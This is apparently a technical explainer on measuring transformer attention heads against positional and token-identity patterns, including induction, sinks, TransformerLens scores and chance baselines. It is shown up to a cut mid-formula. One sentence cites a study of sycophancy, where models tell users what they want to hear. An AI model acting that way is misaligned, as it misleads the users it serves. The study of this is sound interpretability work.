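# How much of transformer attention follows simple positional and token-identity patterns, and how the share is measured per head

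## Attention weights and the patterns being counted

Attention is the operation that carries information between tokens in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Tokens are the units of text a model works on, usually words or pieces of words. For each token, the model divides a fixed amount of attention among that token and the ones before it. Much of this attention goes to predictable places, such as the first token of the text, the previous token, or an earlier copy of the same token. Researchers have measured how much. Their measurements are also relevant to some mathematical theories of transformers, which assume that attention takes such forms.

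A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms every token's vector separately. Only the heads move information from one token to another. The heads of a layer run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and each adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that adding the heads' results separately is equivalent to the older description, in which a layer stacks the results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Because the contributions add up, it makes sense to measure a model head by head.

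### One row of attention weights

A head computes three short vectors for each token. The query represents the token when it attends, the key represents it when other tokens attend to it, and the value holds the information it passes on. To score a pair of tokens, the head takes the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, a number that grows as the two vectors align, and divides it by a constant. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, give the standard formula. For the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* it comes to

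$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

where *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector, *s* is the score and *a* is the attention weight. The step from scores to weights is the softmax. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights of one query sum to 1. The sum stops at position *i* because a model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to it. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later key to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into zero.

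Take the sentence "Yesterday the cat quietly watched the dog", with one token per word, and let the query be the second "the", at position 6. Suppose that some head produces these scores:

| Position | Key | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yesterday | 2 | 7.39 | 0.467 |
| 2 | the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
| 3 | cat | 1 | 2.72 | 0.172 |
| 4 | quietly | 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
| 5 | watched | 1 | 2.72 | 0.172 |
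| 6 | the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 |

"Dog" comes after the query, so the causal mask removes it. The exponentials add up to 15.83, and dividing each by that total gives the weights.

A head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no key is relevant. In many models the excess weight then goes to the first token, and researchers call such a key a sink. The weights also depend on the length of the row, which is the number of keys a token can attend to. The first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1. The second token has two keys available, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives half of it to the previous token. At position 1,000 the same head gives the previous token a thousandth.

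The weights then determine how much of each value vector enters the head's result:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The head multiplies this sum by a final matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at position *i*. Stacking the rows of attention weights for all queries gives a square table called the head's attention pattern. Its entries are zero wherever the key comes after the query.

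### Six categories of keys

A category is a rule that picks out some of the query-key pairs in a text. Some rules refer only to positions, others to the tokens themselves. With *x* for the token at a position, and the second "the" again as the query, the usual categories are these:

| Category | Which key *j* counts for query *i* | Key in the example |
|---|---|---|
| First token | *j* = 1 | Yesterday |
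| Current token | *j* = *i* | the (position 6) |
| Previous token | *j* = *i* − 1 | watched |
| Other fixed distance *n* | *j* = *i* − *n*, with *n* at least 2 | quietly (*n* = 2) |
| Identical token | *j* < *i* and *x<sub>j</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* | the (position 2) |
| Induction target | *x<sub>j−1</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>*, with *j* − 1 < *i* | cat |

The sentence was chosen so that the six keys are distinct. Without "quietly", "cat" would be both the induction target and the key two tokens back, and adding up the categories would count the attention weight on "cat" twice.

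Once a text is a few tokens long, every query has a first token, a previous token and a key at each short distance, but often no key that matches the token-identity rules. For example, "dog" does not appear earlier in the sentence, so its query has no identical token and no induction target, and a head that specialises in finding repeats must put its attention elsewhere.

The induction target takes its name from induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the mechanism on the string "a b c a b". An early head attends from each token to the one before it and records in the vector at "c" that the previous token was "b". When "b" appears again, a head in a later layer matches it against that record, attends to "c" and raises the probability that "c" comes next. The target is therefore the token *after* the earlier copy, whereas the identical-token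 category contains the copy itself. Because the mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, researchers often test for it with random tokens. *What Survives the Reset* feeds the model 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and measures the average attention from a token in the repeat to the token that followed its first occurrence.

Defining each attention pattern involves choices that affect the count. For example, if an identical-token count includes each token's match with itself, a head that attends only to its own position gets a perfect score. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), part of a software library for inspecting language models, excludes these self-matches. It represents each category as a mask, a table of ones and zeros with a row for every query and a column for every key. The identical-token mask has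 a one wherever the two tokens match, except on the diagonal, where the query and key are at the same position and the value is set to zero. The code creates the induction mask by shifting the identical-token mask one column to the right.

That shift makes the token after *every* earlier occurrence a target. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) counts only the token after the most recent occurrence. The two rules mostly agree for a rare name. For the fortieth "the" in a chapter, the first rule counts up to 39 keys and the second counts one, so the same head can show quite different induction shares.

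Counts also differ in how they treat fixed distances. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses categories close to the six above but averages the attention over the keys two to five tokens back into a single "local" class. Oskin uses bands that reach 64 tokens back. A share for "local attention" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distances it covers.

All these rules also require exact matches between tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that, in a rhyming text, attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It works like an induction head that matches on sound. A count of induction targets leaves out this attention because "gleam" has not appeared earlier in the text.

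### The 2019 counts

In one of the first counts of this kind, *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran the base version of BERT, a 2018 language model, on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia text, each at most 128 tokens long. For each of the model's 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), they computed the average attention to the current, previous and next token. Most heads gave little attention to the current token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five others put more than half on the next.

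BERT's heads can attend to the next token because the model has no causal mask. It learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. The models that generate text today do have a causal mask, so their heads cannot attend to the next token. The nine clearly specialised heads make up about 6 percent of BERT's total. This figure is not the share of BERT's attention that goes to neighbouring tokens, since a head that puts a fifth of its attention on the previous token adds to that share without reaching the threshold.

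In the same year, Vig and Belinkov's *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) measured the proportion of each head's total attention that went to particular kinds of token in GPT-2 small, which, unlike BERT, has a causal mask. The BERT result is now mainly of historical interest. Oskin's census, from November 2026, covers all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B and sorts the attention from 102,400 queries by the position of the key and the token there.

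### Landing, cause and effect

Saying that a head "follows a pattern" can mean that its attention weight lands on certain keys, that position or token identity caused this, or that the attention affects the model's output. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Given the attention weights, the text and a definition of the pattern, anyone can add up the weights that fit the definition and get the same number. The masks and counts described so far measure only where the weight lands.

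The cause of a positional pattern is harder to establish. Luger and colleagues examined another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that often attends exactly one token back. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and 1776 into "1" and "776". In both cases the head attends from the second piece to the first. A previous-token count includes all of this weight, but the head responds to the pieces of a split word or a year rather than to position alone. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

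On most evidence, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small is a plain previous-token head. Vig and Belinkov measured how much each head's weights change from one text to another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and this head scored 0.004, the lowest value in the model, which suggests that its attention depends on position alone. But *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) broke the head into components on a prompt in which "went" follows "John", and found that those representing "name" and "follow a name" contributed strongly to the attention between the two words. Removing these components, together with some that are active on nearly any text, suppressed the pattern. The findings are compatible because a head can attend to the same relative position every time while different content contributes on each occasion. A single pair of words cannot show how much of the pattern content accounts for in general.

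Sometimes the cause of an attention weight can't be seen in the tokens. Luger and colleagues found a head in which "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", attended to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text with a weight of 0.87. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and a previous head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A table of positions and tokens would list the original weight under the distance between the two words, or leave it unclassified.

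The effect of attention on the output also depends on the value vectors. In the worked row, "Yesterday" receives a weight of 0.467 and "cat" 0.172. If the value vector at "Yesterday" has length 0.1 and the one at "cat" has length 2, their contributions have lengths of about 0.05 and 0.34, so "cat" contributes about seven times as much despite its smaller weight. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it reads there and passes on.

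Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of the attention went to a special marker that separates pieces of text. They also calculated that, from layer 5 onward, small changes in the attention to this marker would have very little effect on the model's training error. They tentatively concluded that heads attend to the marker when their usual function does not apply.

Later work relies more on intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier experiments by Serrano and Smith, in which removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little, while removing tokens with little attention was sometimes disastrous. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. In the model it tested, head 12 in layer 26 showed the largest shift in attention when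 the prompt introduced a persona that invited flattery, but removing that head barely changed the model's answers. The paper therefore uses attention patterns only to select candidate heads, then switches them off and compares the damage with that from switching off random heads in the same layers.

Theories of transformers rely on claims about both where attention lands and why it lands there. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) proves what a two-layer transformer can compute by constructing one in which each first-layer head attends at a single fixed distance, whatever the tokens are, and the second layer matches tokens. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) guarantees, for an idealised learning procedure, that a model will handle longer inputs than it trained on if the task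 has a certain kind of solution. In that solution, the special positional term in each attention score depends only on the distance between query and key, and is zero beyond some limit. A large previous-token share in a real model would fit the first layer of D'Angelo and colleagues' construction. But the head that joins "ability" to "interpret" would also add to that share, even though it attends one token back because of what the tokens are, which the construction rules out.

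## Scoring one head against one pattern

To measure how much of a head's attention goes to the previous token, a researcher runs a text through the model and adds up the head's attention weights where the key comes just before the query. The head detector in TransformerLens automates this for any pattern that a mask can describe.

### The basic calculation

The detector runs a text of *T* tokens through the model once and stores every head's attention pattern. The user then names one of three built-in masks or supplies another table of the same size. The built-in masks cover the previous token, the "duplicate token" (the identical-token category) and the induction target. The default score, "mul", multiplies the mask *M* and the weights *a* entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the total weight:

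$$\text{mul} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\, a_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}}$$

Each query's weights sum to 1, so the total is *T*, and the score is the average share of attention a query gives to the category.

Suppose that a head produces these weights for "the cat saw the cat":

| Query | the (1) | cat (2) | saw (3) | the (4) | cat (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (1) | 1.00 | | | | |
| cat (2) | 0.70 | 0.30 | | | |
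| saw (3) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | | |
| the (4) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| cat (5) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The induction mask has two ones, because the second "the" should attend to the first "cat" and the second "cat" should attend to "saw". The head's attention weights at those positions are 0.50 and 0.60, and dividing their sum by five gives an induction score of 0.22. The previous-token weights are 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which give a score of 0.21 by the same calculation.

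The two scores are almost equal, although the head gives at least half of its attention to the induction target whenever there is one. Part of the reason is that three of the five queries have no induction target, so even a perfect induction head would score only 0.40 on this text. Also, two thirds of the previous-token score comes from the query at position 2, whose previous token is also the first token. The first query has no previous token, so a perfect previous-token head would score 0.80 on five tokens and 0.99 on a hundred.

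### Predicting the whole pattern

The detector's other score, "abs", compares the head with a full predicted pattern. It adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual weights, divides by the number of queries and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\text{abs} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i,j} \left| a_{ij} - M_{ij} \right|$$

The TransformerLens documentation (*transformer_lens.head_detector module*) recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise tests of what a head does. Its example is a head that should give 0.2 of its attention to one key and 0.8 to another. If the mask marks both keys, "mul" is 1 however the head divides its attention between them. If the pattern instead specifies the 0.2 and 0.8 weights, "abs" is 1 for a correct split, 0.4 for an even split and −0.2 if the weights are swapped.

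This advantage disappears with the built-in masks, which contain only ones and zeros. Where the mask has a one, the difference is 1 minus the weight, and elsewhere it is the weight itself. If the mask contains *N* ones in all, the formula then reduces to

$$\text{abs} = 2\,\text{mul} - \frac{N}{T}$$

*N* and *T* are the same for every head, so on a given text the two scores rank the heads in the same order. In the example, "abs" is 0.04 for induction and −0.38 for the previous token, but most of that gap comes from the difference in mask size.

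The documentation also gives the range of "abs" as −1 to 1, which holds only if no row of the predicted pattern adds up to more than 1. For the fortieth "the" in a chapter, the duplicate-token mask has 39 ones in a single row. A head that divided all its attention among those 39 copies would have a "mul" of 1 for that query and an "abs" of −37. Dividing each row of the mask by its number of ones keeps "abs" within the range, but the mask then predicts that the head attends to all copies equally.

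### What exclusions do

Many heads put so much attention on the first token that any other pattern looks negligible. A head with 0.95 on the first token, 0.04 on the previous token and 0.01 elsewhere scores 0.04 as a previous-token head. The detector's option to exclude the first token sets the first column of the table to zero before summing the attention. The score is then 0.04 divided by the remaining 0.05, or 0.80.

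Both numbers are correct, since the head gives 4 percent of its attention to the previous token, which is 80 percent of what it doesn't give to the first. The second figure helps show where the rest of a head's attention goes, but it can make a weak pattern look dominant unless the excluded amount is reported with it. In the five-token example, excluding the first token removes 2.8 of the 5 units of attention, raises the induction score from 0.22 to 0.50, and lowers the previous-token score from 0.21 to 0.16.

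Exclusion also makes the result depend on whether we average the queries' separate shares or divide the sums. The two methods agree when every query's attention totals 1, but after exclusion the totals differ. In the example, the queries at positions 2 to 5 have 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80 of their attention left, and the induction target receives 0, 0, 71 and 75 percent of what is left. The plain average of those percentages is 37 percent, while the ratio of sums is 50 percent. "Mul" uses the ratio of sums, which gives more influence to queries with more attention left. The plain average counts a query with 1 percent of its attention left as much as one with 90 percent left, so it can depend heavily on tiny weights.

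With "abs", excluding the first token removes its column from the differences but does not rescale the rest. For a typical query, the score of the head with 0.95 on the first token rises from −0.92 to only 0.03. If a query has no key in the category and the head puts all its attention on the first token, no differences are left and the query gets a perfect score of 1. A head that attends only to the first token would therefore score very high as a duplicate-token head on a text with few repeated words.

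The April 2026 code also ignores some of the user's settings. If the user names a built-in mask and supplies a list of texts, the detector scores each text with its default settings, so it ignores any requested exclusions and uses "mul" even if the user chose "abs". When "mul" excludes a token, it overwrites the stored attention weights, so a later call that reuses the same stored run leaves out the first token even if the user no longer asks for that.

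Excluding the first token may not remove every sink. *PeekKV* (2026), a method that scores heads to manage a model's stored keys and values, found a second sink in Mistral-7B at the first token that contains a newline. This token received 5.5 to 8.9 percent of the attention mass in 12 of the 13 tasks of RULER, a benchmark for long texts. If a head gave 0.90 to the first token, 0.07 to the newline and 0.03 to the previous token, its previous-token score would be 0.30 with only the first token excluded and 1 with both sinks excluded. *PeekKV* therefore ignores everything up to and including the first newline when it scores Mistral's heads.

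Oskin's census of the same model goes further, excluding the start token, the first 64 positions, all newlines and any key that takes more than 5 percent of the attention in its window. These sinks hold 60 percent of the raw attention, so the 8.1 percent of non-sink attention that Oskin reports for the previous token is about 3 percent of all attention. The census measures sink attention separately, as the proportion of queries for which a head puts at least 90 percent of its attention on sinks. Across heads, the median is 3.8 percent and the upper quartile is 22.6 percent.

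### Other ways to score a head

The share of attention mass is one of several statistics, and they can give conflicting results for the same head. One alternative measures how often the key with the largest weight fits the category. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) classifies heads in roughly this way. It replaces each head's output with an average and finds the 1,000 tokens, from 100,000 text samples, whose predictions worsen most. It then checks whether the key with the most attention, the current token and the next token fit a template. The result describes the head on the text where it matters most, which may be a small part of its input.

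Compare the first-token head from above with a more diffuse head that gives 0.30 to the previous token and 0.01 to each of 70 other keys, one of them the first token. As previous-token heads they score as follows:

| Statistic | First-token head | Diffuse head |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention mass | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| The same, first token excluded | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Largest weight is on the previous token | never | always |
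| Overlap with a pure previous-token pattern | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The overlap in the last row is the intersection over union, a measure that Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, use to compare a head's actual pattern *A* with a pattern *Â* that a short computer program predicts from the text:

$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

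The numerator is the attention on which the two patterns agree. If every row of both patterns sums to 1 and they agree on a share *o* of the attention, overlap equals *o*/(2 − *o*). An overlap of 0.70 therefore means agreement on 82 percent of the attention, and an overlap of one third means agreement on half. Under the same condition, "abs" equals 2*o* − 1, so the two measures again rank heads identically. Overlap rewards correct fractional predictions, as "abs" does. It also rewards predicting sinks. For the head with 0.95 on the first token, a program that always points to the first token has an overlap of 0.90.

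Another statistic averages the attention pattern along a diagonal. Each diagonal contains the weights from every query to the key *n* tokens back, so its average measures attention at that distance. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, scored the heads of GPT-2 small on 128 sequences, each made of 100 random tokens and an exact repeat. In the repeat, each token's earlier copy is 100 tokens back and its induction target is 99 tokens back, so attention to either can also be measured along a diagonal.

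Scores for different patterns can be averaged over different sets of queries. Head 5 in layer 0 scored 0.639 for the current token and 0.703 for the duplicate token. These add up to 1.34, but the total couldn't exceed 1 if both averages covered all 200 queries. The duplicate-token score evidently covers only the second half, where earlier copies exist. The current token can receive at most 0.297 of the head's attention in that half, so it must receive at least 0.98 in the first half. The head therefore attends almost entirely to the current token when it has no earlier copy, and mostly to the copy when it does. Averaged over all 200 queries, the duplicate-token score would be about 0.35.

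A researcher who does not know the distance in advance can average along every diagonal and take the largest result. But the diagonal in the bottom-left corner has a single entry, the weight that the last query gives to the first token. For a first-token head, that entry is about 0.95, which is higher than the average along any other diagonal. The search therefore has to leave out the first column or the shortest diagonals.

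Counting the heads of each type requires a cutoff on the score. Yamagiwa and colleagues set theirs largely by rank, applying the previous-token or induction label to heads in the top ten that had no label yet. The top previous-token head scored 0.988, the next 0.533 and the tenth 0.330, and all ten carry the same label. A fixed threshold is more common. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) average the attention a token receives from all queries that can see it, then compute the share of heads where the first token's average exceeds 0.3. They found no principled way to choose the threshold and picked one that was strict but not too sensitive to text length.

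An average over all heads can hide the specialised ones. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measured how much attention special marker tokens give to the name attached to each marker. The average was only 5 to 6 percent, but 21 of the 448 heads exceeded 30 percent and one reached 74.8 percent. Sorting every head by its largest category, on the other hand, labels even heads without a clear specialty. In Oskin's census, the median head's largest category accounts for only 23 percent of that head's non-sink attention.

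### What chance would give

Even a head that spreads its attention evenly gives something to every category. Under the causal mask, the query at position *i* has *i* keys and gives each of them 1/*i*. If *n<sub>i</sub>* of those keys belong to the category, its chance share over the whole text is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{n_i}{i}$$

For the first token, *n<sub>i</sub>* is always 1, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T* is the harmonic number *H<sub>T</sub>*. The chance share is therefore *H<sub>T</sub>*/*T*. The same holds for the current token, while the previous token loses the term for the first query:

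| Category | Chance share | *T* = 64 | *T* = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, or current token | *H<sub>T</sub>*/*T* | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| Previous token | (*H<sub>T</sub>* − 1)/*T* | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Key *n* tokens back, for *n* = 5 | (*H<sub>T</sub>* − *H<sub>n</sub>*)/*T* | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Identical token, for *c* = 0.005 | *c*(1 − *H<sub>T</sub>*/*T*) | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The last row depends on how often tokens repeat. Suppose that each token in the text is an independent draw and that token *v* has frequency *p<sub>v</sub>*. Two positions then hold the same token with probability

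$$c = \sum_v p_v^2$$

The query at position *i* has *i* − 1 earlier keys, each with a weight of 1/*i* and a probability *c* of matching, so its expected identical-token share is *c*(*i* − 1)/*i*. Averaging over all queries gives the formula in the table. The value of *c* depends mostly on the most common tokens. If the top three make up 5, 4 and 3 percent of a text, they alone add 0.005 to *c*. If tokens were drawn at random from 20,000 equally likely ones, *c* would be only 0.00005, a hundred times less.

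Words in real text don't occur independently. A character's name, for example, may appear often in one chapter and not at all in the next. Counting the actual earlier copies for each query avoids assuming independence. If every earlier occurrence counts, the chance share for induction targets is the same as for identical tokens, because each earlier copy has one token after it. If only the most recent occurrence counts, each query has at most one target and the chance share is lower.

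The positional shares fall as the text gets longer, while the identical-token share stays close to *c*, so a fixed threshold can be strict in one test and too easy to pass in another. *Tutorial 5* in the documentation of mlxterp, another library for inspecting models, applies a threshold of 0.3 to the 512 heads of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. On the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", 510 heads pass as first-token heads, 12 as previous-token heads and 22 as current-token heads, so some heads have more than one label. With a start token and one token per word, the text has ten tokens, and an even spread would already give the first one 29 percent. For induction, the tutorial uses 50 random tokens and their repeat, where an even spread would give the target about 1.4 percent. The threshold is about 22 times that share, and only 14 heads pass.

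Chance shares also help interpret low scores. In the test by Yamagiwa and colleagues, a head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.007 for the duplicate token. Head 5 in layer 0 scores about 100 times that, while the tenth-ranked head, at 0.023, scores only about three times that.

The baseline must be averaged over the same queries as the attention score. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that a model attending evenly to 160 tokens would give the first one close to 1/160, so a value of 0.5 is about eighty times an even split. That is right for the last query, but earlier queries can attend to fewer tokens. Averaged over all 160 queries, an even split gives the first token 3.5 percent, and 0.5 is only about 14 times that. *Deneb-Vritra* uses the share of keys that a category occupies as its baseline, which is correct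 when every query can attend to the same keys.

### Selectivity

Selectivity expresses a head's attention as a multiple of chance. For a single query with *T* keys, *k* of them in category *C*, it is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} a_{ij}}{k/T}$$

A value of 1 means the head treats the category like any other keys. Xu computes a close variant for six attention patterns and assigns each head to the pattern with the highest selectivity, if that selectivity exceeds 30. The main test uses 2,000 synthetic sequences of 256 tokens in which a pair "A B" appears once and "A" is repeated as the last token. Xu measures attention only from that last token.

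Xu's printed formula divides the attention on the targets by 1/(*T* − *k*). With one target among 256 keys, the result cannot exceed 255, but the paper reports values up to 98 million. Xu seems to have divided instead by the average weight that the head gives to the other keys, as in the paper's table for a smaller model. That average approaches zero when nearly all attention is on the target, so the result can be that large.

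A head can meet the 30-fold threshold with a small share of its attention on a single target. With 256 keys, about 11 percent is enough, and with 2,048 keys, 1.4 percent is enough. The diffuse head described earlier, with 0.30 on the previous token and 0.01 on each of 70 others, has a selectivity of exactly 30.

High selectivity scores exaggerate small differences in attention. Xu reports a previous-token selectivity of 10,477 for the top head of OLMo 1B and 98 million for the top head of Pythia 1B. If both numbers come from 256 keys, the corresponding attention weights are about 0.976 and 0.999997, so a nearly ten-thousandfold gap in selectivity reflects a difference of 2.4 percentage points in attention.

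Xu checked the labels in a 124-million-parameter model by remeasuring at five query positions, from 50 to 255. Eleven of 14 current-token heads and seven of nine previous-token heads kept their label at all five. Xu attributes the changes mostly to confusion between those two categories. The selectivity threshold of 30 may also contribute, since at position 50 a head must put about 38 percent of its attention on the pattern to reach it.

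An even spread is one possible baseline, but a trained head may have preferences that produce high values at arbitrary positions. Xu therefore also computes each model's induction selectivity for random targets, with 500 draws per model, and treats the 99th percentile as the noise floor. The floor was below 2 in all five models tested this way. A threshold of 30 is therefore far above noise, though a head can pass it while sending most of its attention elsewhere.

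### The choice of text

Gu and colleagues found that fewer heads pass their first-token threshold as texts get longer, especially when the threshold is high. Longer texts add competing keys and lower the share of attention the first token would get by chance, so counts of passing heads are comparable only at the same text length. They use 64 tokens, where a threshold of 0.3 is about four times chance, but at 1,024 tokens it would be about 41 times chance.

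The share of heads above the threshold also depends on the input text. In Mistral-7B, Gu and colleagues counted 97.5 percent of heads above it on natural text, 75.2 percent on random tokens and none on a single token repeated throughout. In GPT-2 XL the figures were 77.0, 70.3 and 62.3 percent. Mistral encodes position only through the distance between tokens, and Gu and colleagues proved that in such models every copy of a repeated token ends up with the same internal vector, which makes the first copy indistinguishable from the rest. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position, which keeps the copies distinct.

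Very small changes to a test text can change the score. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) also obtained a score of zero on texts that repeat a single token, in all five models it tested. Inserting one different token raised the share of heads above the threshold to between 42 and 80 percent in three of the models, but the effect was weak in Mistral-7B and nearly absent in Pythia 1B. Single-token repeats are equally misleading for the identical-token category, because every earlier key is a match. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 93 percent on a 64-token text.

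Testing for induction on repeated random tokens rules out grammar and familiar phrases as explanations and gives every token in the repeat a target. Luger and colleagues average the same kind of attention weights over ordinary text, which shows how much a head uses the pattern in practice. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an online forum post, points out that repeated random tokens are unlike a model's usual input. It describes induction heads with a property that such a test cannot reveal, because the property appears only when a text contains the same sentence in different languages.

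A start token shifts every position by one, which changes the scores. TransformerLens adds one by default, so GPT-2 small returns a seven-by-seven pattern for the six tokens of "The cat sat on the mat", as the course page *induction heads* shows. The start token then becomes the first token for all queries and the previous token for "The". Gu and colleagues leave out the start token in their standard test, so their first-token score measures attention to an ordinary token. The detector's exclusion option removes the first column whether or not there is a start token. Without one, it deletes the attention to the text's first word, including any previous-token, identical-token or induction matches in that column.

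## Counting overlapping categories once

One key can be both the first token and the previous token, so a head's shares for these two categories can add up to more than 100% of its attention even when each share is correct. Measuring how much of a head's attention follows at least one simple pattern therefore requires counting each weight once.

### Where categories collide

Some collisions depend only on position, and others depend on which tokens repeat:

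| Categories | When they pick the same key | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First and current | The query is the first token | Any text |
| First and previous | The query is the second token | "she" in "[start] she had had" |
| First and distance *n* | The query is at position *n* + 1 | The last "had" in the same text, for *n* = 3 |
| First and identical | The first token occurs again | The second "the" in "the cat saw the cat", with no start token |
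| Current and identical | Always, if self-matches count | Every token |
| Previous and identical | A token occurs twice in a row | "had had" |
| Current and induction target | A token occurs twice in a row | "had had" |
| Previous and induction target | A token returns after one other token | "day by day" |
| Identical and induction target | The query's token occurred twice in a row earlier | The last "ha" in "ha ha ha" |

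The current token can also be an induction target when a word is doubled. In "had had", the induction target for the second "had" is the token after the first "had", which is the second "had" itself. TransformerLens removes self-matches from its identical-token mask, but when it shifts that mask to make the induction mask, ones reappear on the diagonal wherever a word is doubled. A head that attends only to its own position therefore gets a small induction score on such a text. In "ha ha ha", the middle "ha" is the previous token, an identical token and an induction target for the last "ha".

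A collision between two positional categories affects only one query per text, so it can involve at most 1/*T* of a head's attention in a text of *T* tokens. That is about 0.1 percent for 1,024 tokens but 10 percent for ten. Collisions that involve token identity have no such limit. They are rare in ordinary prose but can occur on every line in tables or rows of punctuation.

When an attention weight fits two categories, an experiment can sometimes show which one to count it under. In a text that repeats a single token, a first-token mask and an identical-token mask both count the attention from later tokens to the first. When Gu and colleagues replaced GPT-2 XL's learned vector for position 1 with the vector for a later position, the share of heads that passed the first-token threshold on such a text fell from 62 percent to 11 percent or less. The attention to the first token therefore depended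 on its position.

In other models, first-token and identical-token attention merge. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 2 a long run of one word draws about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence. It also proves that as the run gets longer, the model's internal vector for the last copy approaches the one it would compute if that word were the entire text. In the first attention layer, 500 repeats were enough to show the effect. An identical-token mask would count this attention as token matching, although it comes from the same mechanism that makes the first token a sink. No rule based only on positions and tokens can distinguish sink attention from token matching in these runs.

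### A worked example

Suppose that a head reads "[start] she had had" and produces these weights for "she" and for the second "had". Identical tokens include self-matches here:

| Query | Key | Weight | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | [start] | 0.90 | first, previous |
| she | she | 0.10 | identical, current |
| had (4) | [start] | 0.50 | first |
| had (4) | she | 0.05 | none |
| had (4) | had (3) | 0.30 | previous, identical |
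| had (4) | had (4) | 0.15 | identical, current |

For the second "had", the first-token share is 0.50, the previous-token share 0.30, the identical-token share 0.45 and the current-token share 0.15. These shares add up to 1.40, but only 0.95 of the attention falls on a key in any category. For "she", the shares add up to 2.00, but the true total is 1.00. Adding induction targets as a fifth category would raise the sum for the second "had" to 1.55 without changing the true total, because the only induction target is the current token.

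The previous-token share also depends on the counting rule, even when the attention weights stay the same. Averaged over these two queries, it is 0.60 if every match counts. If the first token takes priority, the 0.90 from "she" is excluded and the share falls to 0.15. If identical tokens take priority as well, the 0.30 from "had" is excluded too and the share is 0.

### Rules for counting once

Let *M<sub>c</sub>* be the mask for category *c* and *Q* the number of queries. The raw share *R<sub>c</sub>* is the detector's "mul" score without exclusions, so it counts every match.

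The simplest way to avoid double counting is to combine the masks before adding up the weights. A union mask has a one wherever at least one category has a one, and it gives the structured share *S*:

$$S = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, \max_c M_c(i,j)$$

The residual is 1 − *S*. In the example, the structured share is 0.975 and the residual is 0.025. Computing *S* requires only one extra mask, along with the original weights or at least the overlaps, but it doesn't show which categories the attention belongs to. Raw shares alone narrow *S* to a range, from the largest single share to the smaller of 1 and the sum of all shares. In the example, that range is 0.70 to 1.

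Inclusion-exclusion reaches the same total from the shares and their overlaps. With *R<sub>cd</sub>* for the share on keys that belong to both *c* and *d*, and so on for larger groups, it is

$$S = \sum_c R_c - \sum_{c<d} R_{cd} + \sum_{c<d<e} R_{cde} - \cdots$$

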